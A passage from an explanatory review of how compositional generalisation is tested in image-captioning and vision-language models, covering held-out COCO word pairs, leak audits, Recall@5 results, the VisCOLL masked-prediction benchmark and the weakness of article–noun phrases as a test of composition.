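Jin and colleagues chose the stricter kind of detector. It was trained without attribute labels, so nobody had taught it to distinguish a white horse from a brown one. It may still have seen white horses labelled "horse", much as a captioning model may see photographs whose captions omit the colour. The strictest remedy is to remove the held-out pairs from the detector's data as well and retrain it. Anderson and colleagues needed about five days on eight graphics processors to train theirs, which helps explain why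 researchers reuse existing features. Retraining a model built on web-scale data takes far more computation.

### Errors that make a model look worse

Most of these leaks make a model look better at combining words than it is, but errors in the test set have the opposite effect. Some labels are wrong. In "a small table lamp", "small" describes the lamp, but a parser that attaches it to "table" would put the photograph in the test for "small table". Other labels refer to an attribute that is barely visible, such as a blue stripe on a bus. A caption can reasonably leave out the stripe, and the model would probably omit it even after training on blue buses.

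Training a second copy of the model on all the data, as Nikolaus and colleagues did, helps to tell the two problems apart. Wrong labels and faint attributes lower the scores of both copies. A caption that slips through the filter mainly helps the copy that should never have seen the pair, because the other copy already has plenty of examples, so leaks shrink the gap between their scores. A large gap is therefore good evidence of a failure to combine words even if the split leaks, but a small gap means little until someone has checked for leaks.

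### An audit for a new split

A researcher can check a new split in an afternoon or two, apart from the retraining in the last step.

1. Search the remaining training captions for both words of each held-out pair, ignoring grammar. Read all the matches, or a random 100 if there are too many, and count those in which the attribute word really describes the noun.
2. Look up the nearest neighbours of each word in a set of word vectors. Add missing synonyms, common misspellings and single words such as "kitten", then repeat the search.
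3. Take 100 random training photographs that show the noun but have no caption mentioning the attribute, and count how many show the pair. If 10 of 100 horses are white, about a tenth of all such photographs leak. If none are, the true share is probably below 3%.
4. List every pretrained part of the model, with the data and labels used to train it. For detectors trained on Visual Genome, check the overlap with the test photographs. Visual Genome's image data file gives the COCO number of each image that is in both collections. The attribute labels for those images can also help find white horses that no caption mentions.
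5. Show 50 test photographs per pair to someone who has not read the captions, and ask whether the attribute is clearly visible. Report the share, and score the clear photographs separately.
6. Remove the leaks, retrain the model and test it on the same photographs. If the score on held-out pairs falls by more than it varies between training runs, the earlier score depended partly on the leaks.

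## What do captioning models do when they meet a held-out pair?

Captioning models rarely use a word pair that was missing from their training, even when the photograph clearly shows it. In the 2019 tests, the better of two captioners produced the pair for 6.5% of the photographs, compared with 33.3% when its training included those pairs. Its captions usually named the right object but left out the adjective or verb, or used a different one.

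### Scoring five captions per photograph

Nikolaus and colleagues measured this with Recall@K. The model writes *K* captions for each of *M* test photographs. A parser then finds the captions that contain both words of the pair, or their listed synonyms, with the adjective or verb linked to the noun. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of these captions and $s^m_k$ the *k*th caption for the *m*th photograph. Then

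$$\text{Recall@}K = \frac{|\{m : \exists k \le K \; (s^m_k \in \mathcal{C})\}|}{M}$$

It is the share of photographs for which at least one of the *K* captions contains the pair. Requiring a link to the noun rules out captions such as "a brown horse by a white fence".

Nikolaus and colleagues set *K* to 5 because people often leave the pair out too, so a single caption without it may be as good as most of the human ones. But the model's five captions are less varied than five people's. They come from beam search, which builds captions word by word and keeps only the most probable partial captions at each step. Pantazopoulos and colleagues point out that the resulting captions often differ only in minor details, so if one omits the colour, the other four may omit it as well.

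Recall@5 measures whether a model can produce the pair, but doesn't penalize it for using the pair where it doesn't apply. Every test photograph for "white horse" has a human caption that mentions a white horse, so a model that called all horses white would score 100%.

### Results on the 24 pairs

One of the two captioners was Show, Attend and Tell, which had also done badly on the new triplets of Atzmon and colleagues. The other was Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention ("Bottom-Up"). The last column gives the scores of the second copy of Bottom-Up, whose training data included the held-out pairs.

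| Type of pair | Show, Attend and Tell | Bottom-Up | Bottom-Up, trained on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, animate noun | 3.7% | 5.4% | 42.7% |
| Colour, inanimate noun | 10.5% | 10.9% | 38.7% |
| Size, animate noun | 0% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Size, inanimate noun | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Transitive verb | 1.6% | 11.6% | 39.6% |
| Intransitive verb | 2.2% | 10.3% | 39.5% |
| All 24 pairs | 3.0% | 6.5% | 33.3% |

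The 33.3% is low mainly because many photographs are in the test set because of a single human caption, and the attribute may be barely visible in them. Recall for the second copy rises to 46.5% on photographs where at least two of the five human captions contain the pair, 58.3% with at least three, 64.9% with at least four and 75.2% with all five. The fair comparison for Bottom-Up's 6.5% is therefore 33.3%, not 100%.

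Some differences between types of pair depend on a single pair. Nikolaus and colleagues suggest that colours are easier to describe on inanimate objects because their colours vary more. But Bottom-Up scored 24.1% on "red bus", and without that pair its average for inanimate objects drops from 10.9% to 6.6%, close to the figure for animals.

They also suggest that transitive verbs are easier because the photograph shows the object of the action, such as the cake someone is eating. This may be right, but the 2019 scores are weak evidence for it. Bottom-Up's lead on transitive verbs depends on one pair, "horse eats", which often means grazing. Without that pair, its average for transitive verbs is 8.9%, lower than for intransitive ones. When Bugliarello and Elliott retested the model in 2021 with a wider beam search, transitive verbs came out ahead even without "horse eats", by 21.4% to 16.7%.

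### What the captions contain instead

For held-out pairs with an adjective, the captioners either used no adjective or described some other property of the object. Bottom-Up described a small plane as "a white and green airplane on a field", which is accurate but gets no credit. For pairs with a verb, they often chose a vaguer phrase, such as "a man sitting with a plate of food" for a man eating, and sometimes wrote only a noun phrase.

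Elliott's slides include a rarer error. Bottom-Up captioned a photograph of a white horse "a brown and white cow standing on a lush green field". The model kept "white" but changed the animal, producing a combination it could have learned from its training captions. One example cannot show why this happened, but we would expect it if familiar word sequences can outweigh the image.

### Why sizes are a special case

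The size pairs are a poor test of composition because they require a model to know what an object is being compared with. A big bird, for example, is only big for a bird. Linguists call the group that sets the standard a *comparison class*.

Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, built artificial scenes in which the comparison class is visible. Each scene has five to nine coloured shapes, and a model has to judge whether a sentence such as "the white rectangle is a big rectangle" is true. In the hardest version of the task, only the other rectangles count. A shape is big if its area is above the threshold

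$$T = \text{Max} - k\,(\text{Max} - \text{Min})$$

where Max and Min are the largest and smallest areas in the comparison class. The value of *k* varies randomly around 0.29, a figure from an earlier study of how people use "tall", to imitate disagreement between speakers. With *k* at 0.29, a square of area 80 is big among squares ranging from 30 to 100, where the threshold is 79.7. It is small among squares ranging from 60 to 120, where the threshold is 102.6.

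The best of three models, a network called FiLM, judged 88% of the sentences correctly when all combinations were in training. Pezzelle and Fernández then trained it with "big" only for circles and rectangles and "small" only for squares and triangles. It scored 85% on these combinations and 15% on the reverse ones, where guessing would give 50%. A score so far below chance means the model had learned a rule for each noun and ignored the adjective. For example, it accepted any sentence about a sufficiently large circle, whether the adjective was "big" or "small".

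But this split is harsher than the one on COCO. Every training sentence about a circle used the word "big", so the adjective added no information to the noun, and training didn't discourage the model from ignoring it. In COCO, most nouns occur with many adjectives.

COCO has a different problem because its pictures usually don't show the comparison class. A photograph of one plane on a runway doesn't show how big planes generally are. Even when trained on the pairs, Bottom-Up scored 0% on "big cat" and 0.7% on both "small cat" and "small table". It scored 58.3% on "big plane" and 39.2% on "small plane", but Nikolaus and colleagues suspect that such scores reflect which adjectives often accompany a noun, not an understanding of size. Recall@5 can't rule this out, because a model that writes "a large plane" in one caption and "a small plane" in another gets full credit for both pairs.

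The captioners' overall failure doesn't depend on the size pairs. On the other 16 pairs, Bottom-Up averages 9.6% when they are held out of training and 40.1% when they are included.

### Matching captions to photographs

The most informative comparison in the 2019 paper is with VSE++, an image–sentence ranking model that doesn't write captions. It turns photographs and captions into vectors and learns to place each photograph close to its own captions. Given a photograph and a list of captions, it ranks the captions by how well they match the photograph.

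Nikolaus and colleagues had to adapt Recall@5 for this task. For each test photograph, they mixed its five human captions with captions of 1,000 other photographs. Each of the other captions contained only one word of the held-out pair, such as "white" or "horse" for "white horse". The model succeeded if at least one of its five top-ranked captions contained the pair.

| Model | Trained without the pairs | Trained with the pairs | Difference |
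|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up, writing captions | 6.5% | 33.3% | 26.8 points |
| VSE++, ranking captions | 46.3% | 47.0% | 0.7 points |

Removing the pairs from training hardly affected the ranking model. Nikolaus and colleagues concluded that ranking models generalise to new pairs and that the captioners fail mainly because their language-generating part assigns low probabilities to unfamiliar combinations.

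The comparison is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears, because the ranking task doesn't require composition. A model that recognises whiteness and horses separately would rank a caption with both words above one with only "white" or only "horse", without identifying what is white. It could also rely on other details, such as a church behind the horse, which the photograph's own captions may mention and few of the others will. A model that ranks a photograph's own five captions highest always succeeds, because at least one of them contains the pair.

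A stricter test would include captions that differ from the correct one only in the word being tested, such as "a brown horse outside a church". Without such captions, the 0.7-point difference shows that the missing pairs did little harm to this kind of matching, but not that the model can combine the words.

Other ranking models do lose accuracy on unfamiliar combinations. *Visually Grounded Concept Composition* (2021) trained three models on Flickr30k and tested them on COCO, where they had to pick out the photograph that matched a caption from a set of 1,000. One test used ordinary COCO captions, and the other used captions chosen so that their combinations of concepts differed as much as possible from those in training.

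| Model | Ordinary captions | Unfamiliar combinations |
|---|---|---|
| VSE | 25.6% | 21.8% |
| ViLBERT | 30.5% | 24.4% |
| COMPOSER | 33.8% | 29.2% |

The figures are the share of captions for which the model ranked the right photograph first. All three models lost between 14% and 20% of their accuracy, including COMPOSER, the paper's own model, which was designed to build a caption's meaning from its parts. Captions with unusual combinations may be harder for other reasons too, so the drop is not a pure measure of composition. Still, it suggests that VSE++'s near-zero loss came from an easy test as well as a good model.

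### Does the model see the colour?

Elliott, one of the researchers behind the 2019 paper, presented three more direct checks in his 2020 talk. The first used a captioner that estimates how likely various words are to apply to the photograph before it writes a caption. For "brown dog", it gave "dog" an average probability of 0.98 and "brown" 0.74, yet its Recall@5 was 0. Elliott concluded that the image-processing part was not the problem. But a high probability for "brown" only means that the model detected brown somewhere in the photograph, so the check doesn't rule out a failure to bind the colour to the dog.

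His second check compared the probabilities of almost identical captions. "A small dog sitting in a car seat" had a log-probability of −7.57. Adding "black" before "dog" lowered it to −10.23, "brown" to −11.38, "white" to −12.37 and "green" to −16.83. If these are natural logarithms, the caption without a colour is about 14 times as probable as the one with "black" and 45 times as probable as the one with "brown". Captions with a colour are less probable partly because each extra word multiplies the caption's probability by a number below one. Beam search selects the most probable captions, so it tends to leave out colours even when the pair is familiar. A held-out pair has this disadvantage as well as being unfamiliar.

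In the third check, Elliott forced the model to put an adjective before the noun by adding part-of-speech tags to the captions, and Recall@5 rose to as much as 17.8%. The model could evidently choose the right adjective in some cases where it would normally have used none. This is the best evidence that much of the failure comes from generation. The score was still well below what training on the pairs achieves, so forcing an adjective solves only part of the problem.

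### Choosing a better caption

If a ranking model can recognise a good caption that a captioner considers improbable, the two can work together. Nikolaus and colleagues built a model, BUTR, that learns both tasks at once. It extends Bottom-Up with a ranking component that turns the image and the caption into vectors and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. The ranking part of training minimises

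$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; \alpha - S + S_{\text{caption}}) + \max(0,\; \alpha - S + S_{\text{image}})$$

Here $S$ is the similarity between an image and its own caption, $S_{\text{caption}}$ is the similarity between that image and the closest wrong caption, and $S_{\text{image}}$ is the similarity between the correct caption and the closest wrong image. The loss is zero only when $S$ exceeds both $S_{\text{caption}}$ and $S_{\text{image}}$ by at least a margin $\alpha$. The model is also trained in the usual way for captioners, by raising the probability of each word in the human captions.

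The model generates 100 candidate captions for a photograph by beam search, and the ranking component reorders them by similarity to the image. The five highest-ranked captions count towards Recall@5.

Learning to rank did not improve recall by itself. BUTR scored 6.5% without the reordering step, the same as Bottom-Up. With reordering, recall doubled to 13.2%. It rose to 26.0% for colours of inanimate objects and 20.3% for transitive verbs, but stayed below 1.5% for both kinds of size pair. Reordering can only select from the 100 candidate captions, so it cannot help when none of them contains the pair.

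Part of the improvement over Bottom-Up probably came from searching more candidates. Bugliarello and Elliott later found that widening the beam from 5 to 100 raised Bottom-Up's score on validation photographs from 7.8% to 9.5%. BUTR scored 15.0% with the same beam, so reordering still gave a clear advantage.

Compared with Bottom-Up, reordering lowered two standard measures of caption quality, BLEU (from 32.6 to 28.8) and CIDEr (from 98.1 to 92.7), but raised a third, SPICE (from 19.1 to 20.4). Nikolaus and colleagues attribute the lower BLEU score to more varied captions. The share of captions not found in the training data rose from 56.4% to 93.6%, close to the 95.3% for captions written by people. A researcher choosing between the two models by BLEU would pick Bottom-Up, even though the model with reordering was twice as good at using held-out pairs.

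### Planning the grammar first

Bugliarello and Elliott tried to change how the captions are generated. A captioner learns which words usually follow each other, so it gives "white" a low probability before "horse" if the pair never occurred in training. They had the model also predict the grammatical form of the sentence. Once it has predicted that an adjective comes next, "white" competes mainly with other adjectives and no longer with "horse".

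Three designs train a captioning model to write part-of-speech tags as well as words. For "a white horse eats", the *sequential* design first writes all the tags (article, adjective, noun, verb) and then all the words. The *interleaved* design writes each tag just before its word. In the *multi-task* design, one model learns to write either the tags or the words, depending on a marker at the start.

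The four sets of tags were chunks, parts of speech, dependency labels, and categories from combinatory categorial grammar. Chunks mark phrases, such as noun phrases, and parts of speech mark word classes. Dependency labels show a word's grammatical role, and the combinatory categories also encode what a word can combine with. As a control, Bugliarello and Elliott gave every word the same meaningless tag. Without tags, Bottom-Up scored 9.5% on the validation photographs, and the table shows its scores with them.

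| Tags | Sequential | Interleaved | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless tag | 8.7% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Chunks | 10.9% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Parts of speech | 9.5% | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Dependency labels | 11.1% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Categorial grammar | 10.6% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

Interleaved parts of speech gave the best result, a gain of 2.3 points. But the meaningless tag gained 1.0 point in the same design, so a good part of the gain may come from separating neighbouring words rather than from grammar. The differences between the tag sets are small, and the paper reports no variation between training runs, so their exact ranking may be due to chance.

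Three of the 24 pairs account for about two thirds of the total improvement. "Blue bus" rose from 6.5% to 22.7%, "white truck" from 17.6% to 30.6%, and "red bus" from 16.1% to 24.0%. "Brown dog" fell from 1.7% to 0.5%, and the size pairs stayed near zero.

Bugliarello and Elliott then added interleaved part-of-speech tags to three models and compared them on the test photographs. The models were the original BUTR, a version of BUTR with an improved ranking component, and the Meshed-Memory Transformer, a leading captioner of the time. They introduced the improved BUTR because the tags had made the original worse at matching captions to photographs.

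| Model | Recall@5 without tags | Recall@5 with tags | CIDEr without tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 9.2% | 11.1% | 94.4 |
| BUTR, improved version | 13.5% | 15.4% | 91.0 |
| Meshed-Memory Transformer | 10.1% | 12.1% | 115.7 |

All three models gained about two points, which makes it less likely that the effect is a fluke of one architecture. The last column shows that progress on ordinary captioning had helped little with held-out pairs. The transformer was 21 points better than Bottom-Up on CIDEr but less than one point better on Recall@5. These recall scores can't be compared directly with the 6.5% and 13.2% from 2019, because Bugliarello and Elliott used the wide beam for every model and prepared the data with slightly different software.

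### Rewarding overlap with human captions

Many captioners go through a second stage of training that rewards captions for a high CIDEr score. Pantazopoulos and colleagues measured its effect in 2022, and theirs appears to be the latest captioning result on this split. They trained the Meshed-Memory Transformer without the first group of six pairs and tested it before and after this stage. CIDEr on the photographs with held-out pairs rose from 105.9 to 116.1, but Recall@5 fell from 11.8% to 7.45%. In 2019, Bottom-Up averaged a Recall@5 of 9.1% on the same six pairs when they were held out, and 43.2% after training on them.

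They attribute the loss to CIDEr, which rewards agreement with the human captions, most of which don't mention the pair. A model that writes "a blue bus" when four out of five people wrote "a bus" may lose reward for a correct description. The second stage had almost no effect on the most probable caption, which contained the pair for 4.57% of photographs before and 4.65% after. The loss was in the other four captions, probably because the five had become more alike.

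These scores are out of date, because the captioners learned to write from about 80,000 photographs, while current models learn from web data in which white horses are common. The most lasting result is that a model can fail this kind of test by leaving out a word it could have chosen correctly. Masked prediction, which Xu and colleagues used for the same 24 pairs in 2023, doesn't let the model leave the word out.

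## Why do article–noun phrases fail to measure composition?

An article–noun phrase such as "the car" names an object without describing it. To predict the phrase when it is masked, a model has to recognise a car and know that English usually puts an article before a noun, but it doesn't have to combine two concepts. Xu and colleagues made this objection in 2023 to the masked-prediction test that Jin and colleagues published in 2020. The objection seriously weakens the test's overall scores as evidence about composition, but it matters less for the held-out pairs, which Jin and colleagues scored separately.

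### Learning from a changing stream

The test is called VisCOLL, short for "visually grounded continual compositional language learning". Its designers wanted to imitate how children learn language from experience that changes over time. The models see each captioned photograph once, and the mix of objects shifts gradually, so apples may be common at first and rare later. Networks trained this way tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Much of the work on VisCOLL compares ways to prevent it.

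The early version of the paper, *Visually Grounded Continual Learning of Compositional Semantics* (Jin, Du and Ren, 2020), reports accuracy for each type of word, while the final version reports scores for whole phrases. The COCO data contain about 640,000 training and 28,700 test examples, and the Flickr30k data contain about 456,000 and 15,300.

On COCO, a program chose the spans to hide by searching the captions for a noun with an optional article or adjective before it and an optional verb after it. The spans average 2.5 tokens, which are words or parts of words. On Flickr30k, Jin and colleagues used the noun phrases annotators had already marked, so they did not score verbs there.

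The noun also determines the order of the stream. Each of COCO's 80 object categories is common during its own period, as is each of 1,000 nouns in Flickr30k. These periods overlap, and the model gets no signal when one ends and another begins.

The final version tests two transformer networks, VL-BERT and LXMERT. *Experience replay*, the simplest protection against forgetting, stores a random sample of 1,000 or 10,000 earlier examples and mixes some of them into each new training step.

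### One score for the whole phrase

The main measure is log-perplexity. If $W$ is a hidden span of $N$ words and $P(W)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct span, then

$$\text{PPL}(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\log P(W)$$

A lower log-perplexity is better, and zero means that the model predicted every word correctly with complete certainty. A log-perplexity of 2.31 corresponds to choosing among about ten equally likely words, because $e^{2.31}$ is about 10.

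VL-BERT scored 2.31 on COCO with 10,000 stored examples, 3.15 with 1,000, and 5.04 without any protection against forgetting. A score of 5.04 corresponds to a choice among about 150 words. The final version also uses BLEU. Models trained on the shifting stream scored 20 to 40 BLEU points lower than models that saw the same data once in random order.

Log-perplexity and BLEU sometimes rank methods differently. On Flickr30k with 1,000 stored examples, the A-GEM method had a log-perplexity almost 0.5 better than the alternatives but a worse BLEU score. Jin and colleagues suggest that A-GEM gave its wrong answers lower probability, which improves log-perplexity without making any more answers correct.

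Some of the BLEU results suggest that a model can get much of its score without combining concepts. When Jin and colleagues blanked out the photographs for models with 10,000 stored examples, BLEU fell by only about 5 points, so the models could predict much of the answer from the rest of the caption. The unprotected VL-BERT got roughly a quarter of single words right (26 on BLEU-1) but almost never two in a row (about 1 on BLEU-2). In the early version, a similar model without protection predicted only 0.5% of nouns and 1.6% of adjectives correctly, compared with 21% of verbs, so many of the single words VL-BERT got right were probably articles.

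### What "the car" does not test

Xu and colleagues write that most of the spans are an article and a noun, "like the car and a man", and that these name single objects rather than compositional concepts. Suppose the caption is "a man washes the car in his driveway" and the model has to fill in "the car". It can get "car" from the photograph or guess it from "washes" and "driveway". The photograph doesn't help it choose between "the car" and "a car", since both describe the same scene. If the hidden words were "red car", the model would also have to identify the colour and combine it with the noun.

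Articles are also a poor choice for a compositional split because they go with almost any singular countable noun. If a researcher removed "the horse" from training but kept "a horse" and "the dog", a model could still correctly caption a photograph of a horse with "a horse". If it wrote "the horse", it would only show that it knows how articles work. Removing "a horse" as well would leave mainly plurals and phrases with an adjective, such as "a brown horse". A failure after that might show a gap in the model's grammar, but it would not show that the model is unable to combine two things it can see.

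Nearly every common noun in the captions appears with an article in training. Article–noun phrases in the test set therefore measure how well a model handles familiar combinations, even if the researchers have removed every example of a white horse from the training data.

### How easy words hide a hard one

Averaging causes a further problem, because a large number of easy words can hide a failure on a few difficult ones. Suppose a model has to fill in "a white horse" and gives the correct words probabilities of 0.9 for "a", 0.02 for "white" and 0.6 for "horse". The log-perplexity of the phrase is

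$$-\frac{\log 0.9 + \log 0.02 + \log 0.6}{3} \approx 1.51$$

For "the car", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, it is

$$-\frac{\log 0.7 + \log 0.5}{2} \approx 0.52$$

If 80% of the phrases in a test are like "the car" and 20% are like "a white horse", the overall score is $0.8 \times 0.52 + 0.2 \times 1.51$, or about 0.72.

Now suppose that the model becomes a hundred times less likely to produce "white", so that its probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The overall score only rises to 1.03. "White" is one of three words in a fifth of the phrases, so it has a weight of one fifteenth in the average. The effect depends heavily on the share of article–noun phrases:

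| Share of phrases like "the car" | Score with "white" at 0.02 | Score with "white" at 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.51 | 3.04 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.78 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 95% | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The average can also rank two models in the wrong order. A second model might give "white" a probability of only 0.0002 but do better on "the car", giving both words a probability of 0.9. On the test with 80% article–noun phrases, it would score 0.69 and beat the first model's 0.72 (lower is better), although it is a hundred times worse at predicting the only attribute word in the test.

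These probabilities are invented, but real results in the early version of the VisCOLL paper show a similar pattern. Jin and colleagues compared ordinary experience replay, which picks stored examples at random, with MIR, which picks the ones the model is most likely to forget. Both methods stored 10,000 examples.

| Measure | COCO, random replay | COCO, MIR | Flickr30k, random replay | Flickr30k, MIR |
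|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity (lower is better) | 3.193 | 3.186 | 4.303 | 3.688 |
| Nouns correct | 33.2% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| Adjectives correct | 18.8% | 17.5% | 13.4% | 11.6% |
| Verbs correct | 42.7% | 41.8% | not scored | not scored |

MIR has the better log-perplexity on both datasets, but it predicts fewer adjectives correctly on both and fewer verbs on COCO. A researcher who wanted the method with the more accurate adjectives would choose wrongly from the overall score alone. The differences on COCO are small and could be due to chance. Accuracy also counts only a model's top choice, so one model can give the right adjectives more probability than another and still get fewer of them right. The table shows why a separate score for each type of word is useful, but for these reasons it doesn't prove that easy words hid a loss on adjectives.

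### Nobody seems to have counted the phrases

How much the averages hide depends on how many spans are just an article and a noun. Xu and colleagues say only "most", and Jin and colleagues don't give a figure either.

We can't tell from the average length of 2.5 tokens how many spans are only an article and a noun. If every span began with an article, any span that also had an adjective or verb would have at least three tokens, so an average of 2.5 would mean that at least half of the spans were only an article and a noun. But some spans have no article. If a quarter were single nouns such as "people" and the rest had three words, the average would also be 2.5, even though none of the spans were article–noun phrases.

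*DetermiNet* (Lee, Kumar and Tan, 2023) reports that all but 5.33% of the determiners in Flickr30k phrases are articles. Determiners also include words such as "my", "those" and "some". This figure doesn't show how many phrases lack an adjective, because a phrase like "a white horse" also begins with an article.

Anyone could do the count, because the INK-USC repository contains the VisCOLL data with the position of each hidden span. Its README prints one example from each dataset. In the Flickr30k example, the model has to fill in "a motorcyclist", the kind of phrase that Xu and colleagues object to. The COCO example is the caption "Someone sitting on an elephant standing by a fence", with the span running from position 3 to position 5. Counting from zero, the span is "an elephant standing" if it includes position 5 and "an elephant" if it does not. Only the first contains a word pair, so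 anyone doing the count would first need to check in the code whether spans include their end position.

The count would also need a rule for phrases like "two men" and "a baseball player", which are not strictly article–noun phrases but contain none of the colours, sizes or actions in the COCO split. The most useful result would be a table with the share of each kind of phrase and the model's score on it.

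### The separate scores for held-out pairs

The objection applies less to the other half of the VisCOLL results, the comparison of the 24 held-out pairs with seen pairs that use the same words. All of these pairs contain an adjective or a verb, so the comparison excludes phrases like "the car", however common they are in the regular test set.

Jin and colleagues averaged the log-perplexity within each pair before averaging over the pairs, so common pairs did not count for more than rare ones. All the models did worse on the novel pairs, with both adjectives and verbs. The paper shows the results only as plots, so the exact size of the generalisation gap is hard to read. Longer training may make the problem worse, since models that went through the shuffled data once did better on novel pairs than models that went through it repeatedly. Jin and colleagues suspect that repetition made the models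 fit the familiar pairs too closely.

Some dilution remains if the scores cover the whole span, because "a white horse" still contains an article. Suppose "white" is a hundred times less likely in a held-out pair than in a comparable seen pair, while the other two words are equally likely in both. The gap would be 4.61 if only "white" were scored, and 1.54 when averaged over the three words, which is still easy to see.

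The early version avoids even this problem by scoring one word at a time. For a word $w$, such as "white", it defines *compositional overfitting* as

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{\text{novel}} \text{PPL}(w) - \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{\text{seen}} \text{PPL}(w)$$

The first sum covers the $N_1$ test examples in which $w$ is part of a novel combination, and the second covers the $N_2$ examples in which it is part of a seen one. A positive value means that the model predicts the word less well in novel combinations than in seen ones. Jin and colleagues found clear gaps for almost all of their training methods.

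Jin and colleagues also computed this gap using the replay memory instead of the training set, to see whether replay makes a model depend on the particular pairs it rehearses. With 10,000 stored examples, the gap for verbs was 0.46 larger against the memory than against the full training set, which suggests that replay does create this dependence. But for the nouns in the same pairs, the gap was 0.14 smaller. The results also varied with the size of the memory, and the researchers drew no general conclusion about replay.

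The finding that models struggle with held-out pairs therefore still holds, but the objection weakens any conclusion about composition drawn from the overall scores, including the ranking of training methods. The scores are more useful for measuring forgetting, which was Jin and colleagues' main purpose, because a model that has forgotten the word "car" will do badly on "the car". But even forgetting can differ between words in a way that an average would hide. When dogs became rare in the stream, the model's predictions of "black" in "black dog" got only slightly worse, while its predictions of "big" in "big dog" got much worse.

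### Articles and other determiners have meanings

"The car" lacks composition only in a narrow sense. In the wider sense common in linguistics, a phrase is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. "The car" meets this definition because "the" indicates that the listener should be able to tell which car the speaker means.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, describe determiner–noun phrases as "generally seen as compositional". They tried to predict language models' vectors for 823,000 phrases from the vectors of each phrase's two parts. The best predictor was a weighted sum of the two vectors plus a constant. To their surprise, it worked relatively badly for determiner–noun phrases when they used the vector of a special token that stands for the whole phrase. Whatever the reason, combining a determiner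 with a noun is not always trivial inside a language model.

Some determiners change the meaning of a phrase as much as any adjective does. Bernardi, Dinu and colleagues (2013) point out in *A relatedness benchmark to test the role of determiners* that "to kill many rats" is a fair paraphrase of "to exterminate rats", while "to kill few rats" is not. In their test, a model has to match a noun with the most closely related of six options. For "duel", the correct answer is "two opponents", and the wrong ones include "three opponents" and "various opponents". The best model computed the meaning of each phrase by multiplying its noun's vector by a matrix for the determiner. It chose correctly for 39.3% of the 173 nouns, whereas a model that ignored the determiner scored 17.3%, about the same as guessing.

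Article–noun phrases are a poor test of composition because a photograph usually doesn't determine whether "a horse" or "the horse" is correct. This objection doesn't apply to determiners such as "two", "several" and "no". For example, a researcher could remove "two horses" from training, keep "two dogs" and "three horses", and check whether the model describes a photograph of two horses correctly. Here the photograph does determine the answer, as it does for "white horse".

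DetermiNet tests whether models understand which objects, and how many, a determiner refers to. Lee and colleagues generated 250,000 artificial scenes of two figures at a table with objects on it, covering 25 determiners. Each scene comes with a short request, such as "all apples" or "my apple", and the model has to draw boxes around the right objects. For "an apple", a box around any one apple is correct, but boxes around three apples count as one correct answer and two errors.

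MDETR, the best of three leading vision-and-language models of the time, scored 70.6 out of 100 on average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes match the correct ones. Its score fell to 56.3 when Lee and colleagues hid the determiner and to 11.3 when they hid the noun. So even on a dataset designed around determiners, the model could get about 80% of its score from the noun alone.

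The noun also accounted for most of the early progress in training. After 1,000 examples per determiner, MDETR scored 55.0, about the same as the fully trained model scored without seeing the determiner. Lee and colleagues conclude that until then the model had probably improved at finding objects rather than at understanding determiners. In VisCOLL, too, a rising average may have little to do with the skill a researcher wants to measure. Lee and colleagues could detect this problem in DetermiNet because they also tested the model without the determiner.

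The test still doesn't measure composition the way a compositional split does, because Lee and colleagues don't describe keeping any combinations out of training. If "all apples" occurs in training, a model that handles it correctly may simply have learned that phrase.

### Articles as a test of grammar

Child language researchers have long used article–noun phrases to test whether children can combine words freely. English-speaking children use "a" and "the" almost without error from the start. That could mean that they know the rule, or that they have memorised phrases such as "the bathroom" and "a bath" from what adults say.

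A common measure is *overlap*, the share of nouns that a child uses with both articles out of all the nouns that the child uses with either. It is typically between 20% and 40%, lower than for the adults around them, and some researchers have taken this as evidence of memorisation. But even a speaker who knows the rule perfectly will have a low overlap in a short recording. Most nouns occur only a few times, and each tends to have a favourite article. If a speaker uses a noun $k$ times and chooses its favourite article with probability $b$ each time, the chance that both articles occur is

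$$1 - b^k - (1-b)^k$$

On average, English nouns occur with their more common article 82% of the time ($b = 0.82$). At that rate, the chance of appearing with both articles is 30% for a noun that occurs twice and 63% for one that occurs five times.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, used this kind of reasoning to calculate the overlap expected of a speaker who fully commands the rule. For 12 children aged two to three, the expected overlap was 24.2% and the actual figure was 25.1%. The difference was not significant, so the children's speech is consistent with a grammar in which either article can go with any suitable noun.

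They then tested 45 language models on the same conversations. They gave each model the dialogue up to an article in the child's speech and measured the probabilities it assigned to "the" and "a" as the next word. Thirty of the models passed the overlap test, including several trained on only 10 million words, roughly as many as a child of that age has heard.

Passing this test shows that a model combines articles and nouns freely, but not that it chooses the right article. To test the choice of article, Vázquez Martínez and Yang looked at cases where a child repeats a noun that an adult has just used. A child whose mother mentions "a gate" may answer that he has found "a gate", keeping the article. But if she asks whether he has ever had "an itch", he may refer to "the itch over there", where "an itch" would sound wrong. Adults talking to each other switch articles in 21.5% of such cases,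 and the children switched in 22.6%. Two of the small models that had passed the overlap test switched about 43% of the time, as if their choice of article did not depend on what the speakers were referring to.

Only two of the 45 models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. A model passes if its results do not differ significantly from the human benchmark, so a small difference can decide whether it passes. RoBERTa passed the second test with a switching rate of 23.9%, while GPT-2 failed with 25.2%. Many of the models had probably seen these conversations in training. All 45 models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results don't show how today's leading models would do.

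One model chose the same article as the child in 89.8% of cases but narrowly failed the switching test, so a high score for filling in articles is weak evidence even of understanding articles. VisCOLL is less suited to testing this than conversation, because each caption stands alone and usually has no earlier mention of a car to show whether "a car" or "the car" is correct.

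## What changes when only adjective–noun and noun–verb pairs are scored?

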